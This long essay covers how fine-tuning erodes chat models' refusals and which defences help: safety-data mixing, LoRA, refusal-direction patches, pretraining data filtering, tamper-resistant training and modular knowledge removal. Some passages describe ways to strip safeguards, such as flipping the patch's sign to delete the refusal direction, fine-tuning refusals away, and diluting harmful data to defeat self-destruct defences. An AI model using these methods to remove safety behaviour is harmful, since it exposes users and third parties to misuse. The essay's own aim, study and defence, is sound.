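1. Offer the safeguard as an option, along with a single setting that forces it on everywhere. Cautious organisations can then find problems early. Don't expect many others to use it.

2. Measure what will break before setting a date. Kellas and colleagues did their measurement after the switch, but a maintainer could use the same method beforehand. They downloaded popular files, traced the instructions without running them, and compared the functions with PyTorch's approved list. Just 36 functions outside the list turned up across the 219 incompatible repositories, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. A maintainer with that list could approve the harmless functions or ask a few large projects to stop using them. PickleBall,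 the tool Kellas and colleagues built, instead works out a separate approved list for each library from its source code. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones.

3. Warn people when they run the affected code, and give them a safe alternative in the same release. Fix the library's own calls first. PyTorch also pointed developers to TorchFix, a tool that finds every call with no explicit setting.

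4. Switch the default in test builds, then in a numbered release. PyTorch left about six months between the first warning and the release. Agree a date with frameworks such as Lightning as well, because their users may get no benefit until the framework follows.

5. Keep an opt-out, and make it visible and narrow. An engineer who can't open an old file may otherwise stay on an old version and miss every later repair. The error message should first explain how to approve one function, and only then how to turn off the whole protection. The opt-out should also appear in the code, where a reviewer can question it. PyTorch has a system setting that turns the safe mode off for every call without an explicit choice, which is convenient but easy to overlook.

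6. Remove the old path once few people need it. PyTorch has not got this far. In 2026 torch.save still writes pickle files by default, so developers keep adding to the stock of files that a loader must treat with suspicion. Saving in safetensors would stop that, although old files would still need converting.

### What does not carry over to a model's behaviour

PyTorch's maintainers could list the functions a safe file needs, because loading a model's parameters requires only a few. If a file requires any other function, the loader stops and reports which one. No such list exists for safe answers, so developers can only test a model on thousands of prompts and measure how often it answers badly. That rate depends on the prompts they chose, and reasonable people will disagree about whether some answers are bad.

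The safe loader also had no drawback for most users. Their files opened as before, and those who moved to safetensors often got faster loading. By contrast, a safeguard on a model's behaviour usually carries an alignment tax, so the developer has a reason to weaken it even when it works properly.

A person who turns off the protection for model files also risks their own computer, whereas the harm from turning off protections on a model's behaviour often falls on someone else.

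Safety failures from fine-tuning are also harder to notice. If Fernley's engineer opens an incompatible file, PyTorch stops with an error message describing the problem, but a fine-tuning run that weakens Qwen's refusals finishes without any error.

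## Keeping safety intact through ordinary fine-tuning

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of Meta's chat models, refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After a short fine-tuning run on Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, it gives a plan. None of the 1,600 training examples suggested that robbing banks was acceptable. This is accidental erosion, the loss of safety behaviour as a side effect of fine-tuning for a harmless purpose.

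In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless datasets, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven main models, raising harmful answers by a median of 22 points, and two similar instruction datasets weakened refusals nearly as much. Maths word problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals, although the maths problems raised harmful answers by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo 2 13B.

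Fernley's 6,000 conversations between tenants and agents resemble the Alpaca instruction dataset more than they resemble exam questions. Qwen3-8B, a model of the size Fernley chose, answered 3% of harmful requests before training on instructions and between 23% and 34% afterward. Those runs used LoRA, which reduces the computing power needed by freezing the model's own parameters and training a small add-on. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end up as much as 26 points apart.

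A model that stops refusing might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them but refuse less often. To find out which, Cao and colleagues built probes, simple formulas that score how harmful a request is from the numbers inside a model as it reads the request. They fitted the probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

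In all 138 versions, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before at the last word of the request. But harmful requests had moved closer to harmless ones slightly later in the input, at the end of the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks where the user's message stops and the assistant's answer starts. In the versions with weakened refusals, the typical separation at that point was 38% of its original size, and the more it had shrunk, the more harmful requests the model answered.

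So the model still has the information that a request is harmful, but that information has less influence on the answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues similarly, from the geometry of the parameters, that harmless training disrupts a late step that turns this information into a refusal. A probe shows only what information is present, so the link to behaviour is still only a strong correlation. If this explanation is right, a repair needs to restore one connection, without teaching the model about harm again.

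Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that safety training wears off faster when the fine-tuning data resembles the data that first taught the model to refuse. To test this, they took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had only been pretrained and trained it on instruction following and on safety examples from a pool of about 7,700. One version got the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning task, judged by the model's internal representations of each text, and another got the 5,000 least similar.

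After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the first version answered 44.7% of harmful requests and the second 39.7%. The largest gap was 10.3 points, in a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to summarise chat messages. Results vary enough between seeds that a five-point gap could easily be luck. But the least similar safety data gave the safest model in all eight comparisons that used harmless tasks, and luck is a less likely explanation for that.

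The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the fine-tuning data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the whole pool of safety data answered only 32.3% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca, so a developer shouldn't discard safety examples just because they resemble the customer's data.

Fernley can make little use of this finding, because the comparison requires Alibaba's safety data and developers rarely release theirs (*GR-SAP*, 2026). Hsiung and colleagues prefer that developers keep this data private, since an attacker could use it to design training data that breaks the safeguards. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could make the comparison itself and steer each customer to the model least at risk.

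### How much safety published models have lost

Laboratory runs don't show what happens to the models people publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, surveyed some published models in November. They found about 2,700 derivatives of four popular Hugging Face base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and a keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300. An AI judge then scored each model's documentation on whether it described the task, the training method, the data and safety. The researchers picked a varied set from the top scorers. The main panel had 12 derivatives, eight of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen3 1.7B.

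They tested the panel on 15 public benchmarks and scored each model out of 100 in four areas. The table shows the average change in points from the original chat model. A minus sign means the derivatives did worse.

| Area | Llama derivatives | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Accepting harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
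| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

Even the average loss of 4.9 points overstates how much safety the Llama panel lost by accident. One of its eight "derivatives" is the pretrained-only model, which never had the chat model's safety training. Without that model, the average loss is 3.1 points, and most of that comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO, which lost 14.2. The panel also deliberately includes models whose makers had removed refusals or trained on harmful data.

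The Qwen derivatives instead refused far more harmless requests than the original did. For Fernley, that could mean an assistant that won't discuss a smell of gas. But individual models varied widely around the average. Sushi-Coder, a programming model, lost 13.5 points on harmful requests, while a model trained to call outside tools gained 18.5.

These losses are much smaller than the ones Cao and colleagues produced, probably in part because Han and Takahashi gave every model a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which many real products lack. Their scores are also rough, since the three AI judges who graded each answer agreed unanimously on only 22% of them, and relying on a single judge could turn an apparent gain into a loss.

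The way the survey selected models limits how far its results apply to Hugging Face as a whole. The models in the main panel are much smaller than the most downloaded ones, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a side test of four Llama 3.1 8B derivatives, the average score on harmful requests was 1.4 points higher than the original model's, but the cyberattack score was 8.4 points lower. The documentation filter may also favour careful developers, in which case the typical derivative is worse than those surveyed. Han and Takahashi don't present their averages as rates for the whole site.

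### Who would use a defence against erosion

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *TAMPERBENCH* that defences applied during or after fine-tuning mainly suit companies that control the whole process, because nobody can enforce them on people who download open-weight models. That is a good reason not to rely on them against deliberate removal. But Fernley's engineer would use a defence included in the example script without being forced to, because she copies the script and leaves the settings alone.

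The harder problem is persuading maintainers to include a safety-preserving option, because training libraries compete on speed and memory. The 2026 updates in Axolotl's *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework* include support for new models and ways to train with less memory or across more machines. Unsloth, another popular library, advertises training up to twice as fast. How much an option slows training or increases memory use therefore matters as much as how well it preserves safety.

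### Mixing in safety examples

The most direct defence is to add some harmful requests, each with a safe answer, to the user's training data. The model is then still trained on refusals while it learns the new task.

Hsiung and colleagues measured this on their model with the full pool of safety training. When safety examples made up 3% of the new data, harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca fell from 32.3% to 21.7%, and a general quality score fell from 5.96 to 5.66 out of 10. On chat summarisation, harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 2.7% with no loss in summary quality.

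The choice of safety examples matters a lot. *DataRx* found that examples picked at random from publicly available safety datasets gave inconsistent results and sometimes made a model less safe. Its method prompts the model with each harmful question, compares the answer with a safe one, and picks the questions where the two differ most, because these are the cases the model currently gets wrong. With 1% extra examples, this cut the average attack success rate for Llama 3 8B across seven tasks to 13.7%, compared with 59.2% for random picks.

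Too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless questions, according to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). Generic examples also miss some problems. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes four models that learned answers suitable for research and then behaved badly where privacy mattered. Adding four times as much safety data as training data did not reliably fix this. Fernley could have a similar problem if training on its agents' frank notes about one tenant made the assistant equally frank with another.

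To mix safety examples into users' fine-tuning data by default, a library would need examples for every model it supports. *GR-SAP* suggests getting them from the model itself. Before fine-tuning starts, the library would ask the model a range of questions and add its answers to the user's data. This requires no private dataset, but it can't teach the model to refuse anything it didn't already refuse.

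TRL doesn't do any of this. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's main fine-tuning tool, lists no settings for safety data, so a developer has to find safety examples and add them by hand.

### Keeping the chat template

Chat models learn to refuse requests formatted with a particular template. Red Hat advises developers to reuse that template for further training so that the format stays consistent.

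This is the one defence that the major libraries already support well. TRL applies the model's own template automatically if the data is stored as conversations, and for some model families it adjusts the template for training, as Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* explains. Unsloth's *Chat Templates* links to a list of all the library's templates, and Qwen's guide to Axolotl recommends a data format that works with templates. Fernley's engineer could still miss this defence by pasting her conversations in as plain text, which TRL also accepts, but adding a warning would take almost no work.

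Using the same template for training and serving may not be the safest choice. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that Llama 2-Chat models fine-tuned on maths problems became less safe when developers did this. Safety held up better when they left the safety prompt (a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests) out of training and added it when serving the model. Perhaps fine-tuning with the prompt present makes a model less responsive to it.

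A library could do this automatically by training without the safety prompt and saving the model with a template that includes it. TRL has no such setting. The evidence is from an old model, and developers normally use the same template for training and inference to get the best performance on their task, so a maintainer should first measure how much performance current models lose when the templates differ.

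### Limiting how far the parameters move

Fine-tuning does less damage to safety if it changes the model less. LoRA is the simplest way to do this, although people mostly use it to save memory. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in full on the same instruction datasets, and it then answered 41% to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 23% to 34% after fine-tuning with LoRA.

TRL supports LoRA but uses full fine-tuning unless the developer chooses otherwise. Its default learning rate is 0.00002, the lower of the two rates in the *DataRx* experiments and the rate Cao and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. A cautious learning rate is therefore not enough on its own. For LoRA, the suggested rate in the documentation is about 0.0001, which is sensible for learning the task but reduces the protection.

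More targeted methods restrict only the changes that affect refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) does this by protecting the internal structure that produces refusals. In its tests, ordinary LoRA training on maths problems substantially weakened Llama 3.1 8B's refusals, while the protected version stayed much safer and did about as well at maths. Cao and colleagues did not see this weakening when they trained the same model on the same dataset, so how much the method helps probably depends on the training setup.

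*LookAhead Tuning* (2025) changes the training data but not the training method. It adds the first few words of each answer to the question, so the model has less to learn about how to begin an answer. This fits the finding that the damage appears just before the answer starts. The reported gains on the task match those of ordinary fine-tuning. A library could include this data edit fairly easily, but TRL's settings include neither it nor *RefusalGuard*.

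### Repairing the model afterwards

Han and Takahashi carried out their survey mainly to test a repair that needs no training. They give the original chat model many harmful prompts and many harmless ones, and average its internal state over each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is a direction v associated with refusing. They then change certain parameter matrices W in the fine-tuned model:

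W_new = W + λv(vᵀW).

This increases the part of the matrix's output that lies along v by a fraction λ (0.2 in the small models) and leaves the rest unchanged. Finding the directions, one for each layer, takes a minute or two on a single older chip, and the same patch can be applied to every derivative of the base model.

In the Llama panel, the patch raised the score for refusing harmful requests by 8.5 points. The derivatives had lost 4.9 points, so on average they ended up better at refusing harmful requests than the original. Across all four areas, the patch recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost. In the Qwen panel, it recovered 2.8 of the 7.7 points lost but didn't reduce the main problem, refusal of harmless requests, which became slightly more common.

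The results were worse for larger models. Four derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 5.6 points on harmful requests but lost 7.6 on accepting harmless ones and 2.5 on knowledge and reasoning. Their overall average fell slightly.

Han and Takahashi also tried two older repairs on the Llama panel. RESTA adds back the difference between the original model and a copy with its safety training undone. It raised scores on harmful requests by 5.9 points, made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless ones, and matched the new patch's overall average. SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's internal state while it runs, gained 5.8 points on harmful requests but made the models refuse many more harmless ones. I would lean towards something like RESTA as a default, because developers are likely to switch off a repair that makes their product less helpful.

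TRL doesn't offer this kind of repair, though its companion library PEFT can load and remove the new patch. Three of the eight Llama derivatives had a lower overall average after patching, so a library that applies the patch should also test the result.

### Testing before and after

A library could also run a short safety test before and after training and print the difference. Fernley's engineer would then learn about a problem she currently has no reason to suspect, though the test wouldn't make the model safer.

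Suppose the test has 300 harmful requests. Her Qwen model answers 9 of them before training and 75 afterwards, so the library prints a rise from 3% to 25%. With 300 requests, the margin of error on that 22-point rise is about 5 points either way, which is precise enough to show a serious problem but too imprecise to show a small one. The test should also include harmless requests, because a test without them would have missed the main fault in the Qwen derivatives.

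The developer has to test the finished model, because nothing else predicts the result well. Two runs of the same recipe can differ a lot, and Han and Takahashi found that safety notes in a model's documentation were a poor guide to its behavior.

Testing doesn't affect task performance, but it takes time and needs a second model to grade the answers. Cao and colleagues used two large judges, which agreed on whether the model had complied for 98.7% of the LoRA models' answers. The judges in the survey agreed much less often, perhaps because two of the three were small and many of the questions were ambiguous. A library would need a judge that is cheap to run and reliable enough not to produce misleading numbers.

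Most of the other parts already exist. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes Inspect, an open-source library with over 200 ready-made evaluations. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 204* shows how to use Inspect with Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. Tinker can run tests at regular intervals during training. SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, lets developers pass a finished training job straight to Inspect.

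In both services, though, the developer has to choose the tests. TRL does less, since it leaves evaluation off by default and the metrics it records, such as how accurately the model predicts the next word, don't measure safety.

If I were maintaining TRL, I would add the printed test first. It doesn't change the user's model, so it can't make the model worse, and it would show whether any of the other defences worked on that model.

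### Whether these tools also help people do harm

Safety tools in a training library can be put to other uses. TRL, for example, supports learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. The same code can make a model more careful or more harmful, depending on which answers the raters reward. The method also makes models more useful, so a free, easy-to-use version may speed up AI development in general.

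Han and Takahashi's patch has the same problem in a simpler form. With λ set to −1, the formula deletes the refusal direction instead of strengthening it. Han and Takahashi plan to review their patches for misuse before releasing them. The review may not prevent much misuse, because other researchers had already published the deletion method in 2024, and anyone with the original model can find the direction in minutes.

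The best reply is to ask what a new feature lets people do that they couldn't do before. Someone who wants a harmful model can already fine-tune one on harmful data with any of these libraries, and adding safety examples or keeping the right template doesn't help them. Printed safety test results might help them check whether they had removed the model's refusals, but they can already check this for free with Inspect or with TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues' toolkit. Fernley, which would never have looked for these tools, gets most of the benefit.

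This reply is less convincing for a powerful general method that nobody has yet made easy to use. The first simple library for learning from human feedback probably helped people build more capable models as well as safer ones, and I don't know how to measure well which effect was larger. A maintainer considering a method like that should count faster progress in capabilities as a downside, though that downside looks small for the defaults described here.

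## Building safety into a base model before release

Defences during fine-tuning depend on Fernley's engineer, or on whoever wrote the library she uses. Alibaba can act much earlier, because it chooses Qwen's training data. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and gains most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. A developer can therefore remove dangerous text before pretraining, teach refusals afterwards, and try to make these safeguards hard to undo before publishing the parameters.

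### Leaving dangerous text out of pretraining

If a model has never read about how to make a virus more infectious, someone who removes its refusals gains little. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, close to the size Fernley chose.

The researchers targeted "proxy" knowledge, facts that are fairly harmless themselves but close to what someone would need to make biological weapons. Their filter worked in three steps.

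1. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract key terms such as "pathogen" from 24,453 documents on these subjects.
2. A program searched every training document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two went straight into the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way.
3. A small classifier read the rest and estimated how likely each one was to contain proxy knowledge. Documents above a set threshold were left out. The researchers had trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled examples, so that it could tell risky biology from the ordinary kind.

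Searching for words takes little computation, and the classifier processes less than a tenth of the documents, so the process used only about 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier sparingly in their two main filtered models, though, because they preferred to discard harmless biology rather than let risky text through. For the first 500 billion tokens, they discarded every document the word list caught, 8.42% of the total, without using the classifier. For the last 50 billion, which held more instructions and specialist text, they again used only the word list for one model, which removed 9.36% of documents. For the other they added the classifier, and the two filters together removed 4.96%.

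The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. The researchers tested knowledge of the filtered subjects with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a version in which the model evaluated each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. On the revised multiple-choice test, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal state when it processes harmful text, lowered scores even more.

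### How long the ignorance lasts

Filtering did much better than circuit breaking when the researchers altered the models. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 305 million tokens, on the 24,453 documents used to make the word list. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps.

They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects didn't change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is the more useful result for Fernley, because fine-tuning Qwen on its 6,000 conversations about boilers might weaken the model's refusals but can't teach it virology.

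Ten thousand steps isn't much for a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more. In their review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attack with thousands of steps might cost only tens of dollars.

The harder part for an attacker may be finding material to train on. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than these proxies. But nobody knows how good the material has to be for the attack to work, so it is unclear how much this would hinder an attacker.

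An attacker can also put the relevant text in the prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when they could read the relevant abstract first. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

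How much this matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who has already found the right paper could just read it. But a novice may not know which paper to look for, and a model that understands the subject might be better at finding it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on false biology in the last phase of training, to make them misinformed rather than just ignorant. This was no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subjects. Perhaps the false documents still taught them the vocabulary, which helped them guess the answers.

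### Filtering in larger and commercial models

Results from AI companies are less impressive. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. The filtering cut the model's margin over random guessing by a third on a test of harmful capabilities, and it left the model's useful abilities intact.

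OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Casper and colleagues cite a study of gpt-oss that found filtering ineffective.

That result could mean that filtering fails in strong models, which may work out missing facts from related text, or that this filter was poor. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much text OpenAI removed, what replaced it and how much related knowledge the model lost. Companies rarely publish such details. At the time, no provider that reported filtering had described its method, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post on the same research as the paper. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science and less well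 on narrow topics.

Newer research suggests that filtering still works as models get larger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtered models needed more computing power than unfiltered ones to predict medical text equally well. The ratio grew with model size and reached 7,000 at 1.8 billion parameters. Those are still small models, so the trend is encouraging but doesn't explain what happened with gpt-oss.

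### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

For refusal training, a developer collects harmful requests and writes a refusal for each. In its simplest form, the training then minimises

L(θ) = −log p(r | x; θ),

averaged over all the examples. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x is a harmful request, r is the refusal and p is the probability that the model gives that refusal. The loss L falls as refusals become more likely.

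This formula has no term for the information the model has stored about x. A model that has memorised a recipe for nerve gas but refuses to output it gets the same loss as one that was never trained on it. Training stops changing the model once the refusal is likely enough, and a small change in how the model begins its answers can make it likely enough.

O'Brien explains in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the knowledge therefore stays in the parameters, where an attacker can recover it by fine-tuning the refusals away. Cao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their probes could still detect harmful requests in models that had stopped refusing them.

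Refusal training is still worth doing. Most of Fernley's tenants will never attack the assistant, and for them a model that refuses harmful requests is as safe as one that lacks the knowledge to answer them. Refusals also cover requests that filtering can't address, such as a scam letter, which takes only ordinary writing skill. The two methods also work together. Rathi and Radford could still train their filtered models to refuse medical questions, and O'Brien and colleagues got the broadest protection by combining filtering with circuit breaking.

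### Training against simulated tampering

Refusal training scores the model as it stands on release day. Tamper-resistant training instead scores it after a simulated attack. A well-known version is TAR, from Tamirisa and colleagues' *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In simplified notation, the developer looks for the parameters θ that minimise

E[L_safe(a(θ))] + λ L_keep(θ).

- a is a simulated attack, such as a number of fine-tuning steps on harmful data, and a(θ) is the set of parameters the attacker ends up with.
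- L_safe is high when the attacked model behaves dangerously.
- E is the average over a collection of different attacks.
- L_keep is high when the model, before any attack, has become worse at ordinary work.
- λ sets how much the developer cares about ordinary work compared with safety.

In each round of training, developers copy the model, attack the copy and measure how dangerous it has become. They then look for a change to the original that would have left the attacked copy safer. Calculating that change exactly, through every step of the attack, takes a lot of computation, so developers instead find the change that would make the attacked copy safer and apply it to the original. They also add a correction that protects ordinary performance, then discard the copy and start the next round.

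This takes far more compute than refusal training, because every round includes a whole attack. The model also learns to resist only the kinds of attack in the collection, and a real attacker can choose another. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was delicate and needed a lot of compute. Earlier tests had also found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams attack such defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

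A self-destructing model takes a different approach: it lets the attacker train, but makes harmful training ruin the whole model. To see how, let g_h be the gradient for harmful data, meaning the direction in parameter space that makes the model worse at the harmful task. The attacker steps the opposite way. Let g_b be the same thing for ordinary tasks. If the attacker takes a small step of size η, the loss on ordinary tasks changes by about

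−η (g_h · g_b).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, this number is negative, and the attacker's model gets slightly better at everything. The developer therefore adds a training term that pushes the gradients in opposite directions. The number is then positive, so each step towards the harmful skill makes the model worse at writing, reasoning and other skills, and after enough steps it produces nonsense.

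An attacker can counter this by mixing ordinary text into the harmful data to repair the damage during training. If c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients on the two kinds of text (−1 when they are exactly opposed), an attacker who adds just enough ordinary text to cancel the damage keeps a fraction 1 − c² of the harmful progress per step. At c = −0.5 the attacker keeps 75%, so the defence hardly matters. At c = −0.9 the fraction falls to 19%, which slows the attacker about fivefold. This calculation holds only for one small step, and the developer has to keep the gradients opposed along every path an attacker might take.

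Harmless fine-tuning could also trigger the self-destruct mechanism. If a hospital fine-tuned a self-destructing model on notes about infectious disease, the model might stop writing sensible English, and the hospital might not know why. This is a serious drawback for a base model with thousands of derivatives.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering training data gives a developer one model with the same gaps for every user. A vaccine laboratory might need the virology that everyone else's model should lack, but training a second large model just for the laboratory would be too expensive.

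*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that produces both versions in one training run. For each dangerous subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general parameters and the virology module to predict the next token, but training updates the general parameters on that text less often, or not at all. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete.

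The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject almost as thoroughly as never training on it, and preserved general performance. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible models.

They then fine-tuned the reduced models on malicious data. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. A model treated with MaxEnt, a method for erasing knowledge after training, recovered nearly all of that knowledge, so MaxEnt had only suppressed it.

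GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, as might happen in practice. A filter doesn't remove unlabelled virology text, so the model's general parameters learn from it. GRAM keeps all its modules active on unlabelled text, and most of what the model learned from virology still went into the virology module.

For an open-weight release, a developer could delete the risky modules before publishing the parameters and keep the full model on its own servers for vetted customers. Attackers couldn't switch the deleted modules back on, because the published file wouldn't contain them.

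The evidence so far comes from models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. The researchers hadn't yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. The gap between a reduced model and a full one widened as models got larger, but larger reduced models still knew more about the deleted subjects than smaller ones did. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any product. Its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Hacking is a likely example, since the skills used to find a flaw also help to fix it.

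### How Thinking Machines released Inkling

Thinking Machines, which runs the Tinker fine-tuning service, published the parameters of its Inkling model in July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and its licence lets anyone adapt it. Its release shows that a well-funded developer may rely little on the methods above.

On filtering, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says only that data processing may include removing text "to advance safety or other objectives". The company's longer account, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), treats removing specialised dangerous knowledge, by data curation or later training, as an open research question.

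Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling on tests. It ran its own, gave four outside organisations early access, and examined versions of the model with refusals suppressed to estimate what an attacker could get. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

Under this standard, a new model can be dangerous and still pass if the models already available are equally dangerous. If every developer compares its model with the last release and allows a small increase in risk, the total risk can rise substantially without anyone failing the test. Thinking Machines accepts that matching existing models isn't sufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

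Inkling does have refusal training, and its scores on FORTRESS illustrate the downside of refusing more. FORTRESS tests models on a set of dangerous requests and a set of harmless ones. High scores mean that a model resists misuse on the first set and stays helpful on the second.

| Model | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Inkling (open-weight) | 78.0% | 95.9% |
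| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% |

OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4% and 98.1%, better than Inkling on both measures, so the trade-off isn't fixed. Inkling sometimes complies when a user presents a harmful request as role-play, and Thinking Machines advises developers to add a guard model such as Llama Guard.

Thinking Machines was more cautious with its next model, Inkling 2 Small. It launched the model only on its own service in November 2026 and planned to publish the parameters a week later, after outside testers had finished, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). If the testers had found something alarming, the company could still have kept the parameters private.

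### What makers of popular models report

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten language models released in 2025 for five kinds of safeguard. They chose the most downloaded model from each of ten developers as of that October. They excluded ordinary refusal training because it isn't specific to open-weight models.

| Safeguard | Models whose makers report it | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
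| Choosing or filtering data for safety | 6 of 10 | Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 | |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 of 10 | gpt-oss |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 | |
| Ways to trace copies and derivatives | 0 of 10 | |

Even the six are less reassuring than they look. Alibaba and Google give the subject one to three sentences each, and some of the others describe post-training data, which doesn't affect what a model learns during pretraining. Only IBM, for Granite, has a dedicated section. The makers of DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA and GLM-4.5 don't mention data safety at all. A company may do more than it reports, but Fernley can't choose a base model based on safeguards nobody has described.

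Thinking Machines has since reported testing for tampering and has tried a staged release. Z.AI, which makes GLM, has also co-written a risk framework for open-weight models with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. Tamper-resistant training is still a research topic. In August 2026, Thinking Machines offered researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits to work on this and related problems (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

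### What derivatives inherit, and who pays

Fine-tuned models retain a base model's gaps in knowledge more reliably than its refusals, because fine-tuning on everyday data can erode refusals but can't add facts that the data doesn't contain. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call careful curation of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

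In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that a flaw in a popular base model also spreads to everything built on it. A bad filter is especially hard to fix, because the maker may have to pretrain the model again. Filtering also hinders legitimate biologists, since a company that wants to teach virology to a filtered model will find it as hard as an attacker would.

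Running the filter costs the maker relatively little. If pretraining costs $10 million (an invented figure), a filter like O'Brien and colleagues' adds about $83,000. The maker also has to pay experts to label examples, and the filter removes some useful science along with the dangerous kind. Worse, the maker may not learn that the filter failed until the training run has finished.

Customers won't reward developers for these safety measures. Fernley's engineer would never notice that her model lacked virology knowledge, so the filter imposes no alignment tax on her, but she wouldn't pay extra for it either. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that private developers currently have limited incentives to build strong safeguards for open models.

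*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, since they can't monitor use afterwards. A company that has promised to release a model only if its tests support doing so has a stronger reason to do this, because a filter that survives tampering might let it release a model it would otherwise have to keep private.

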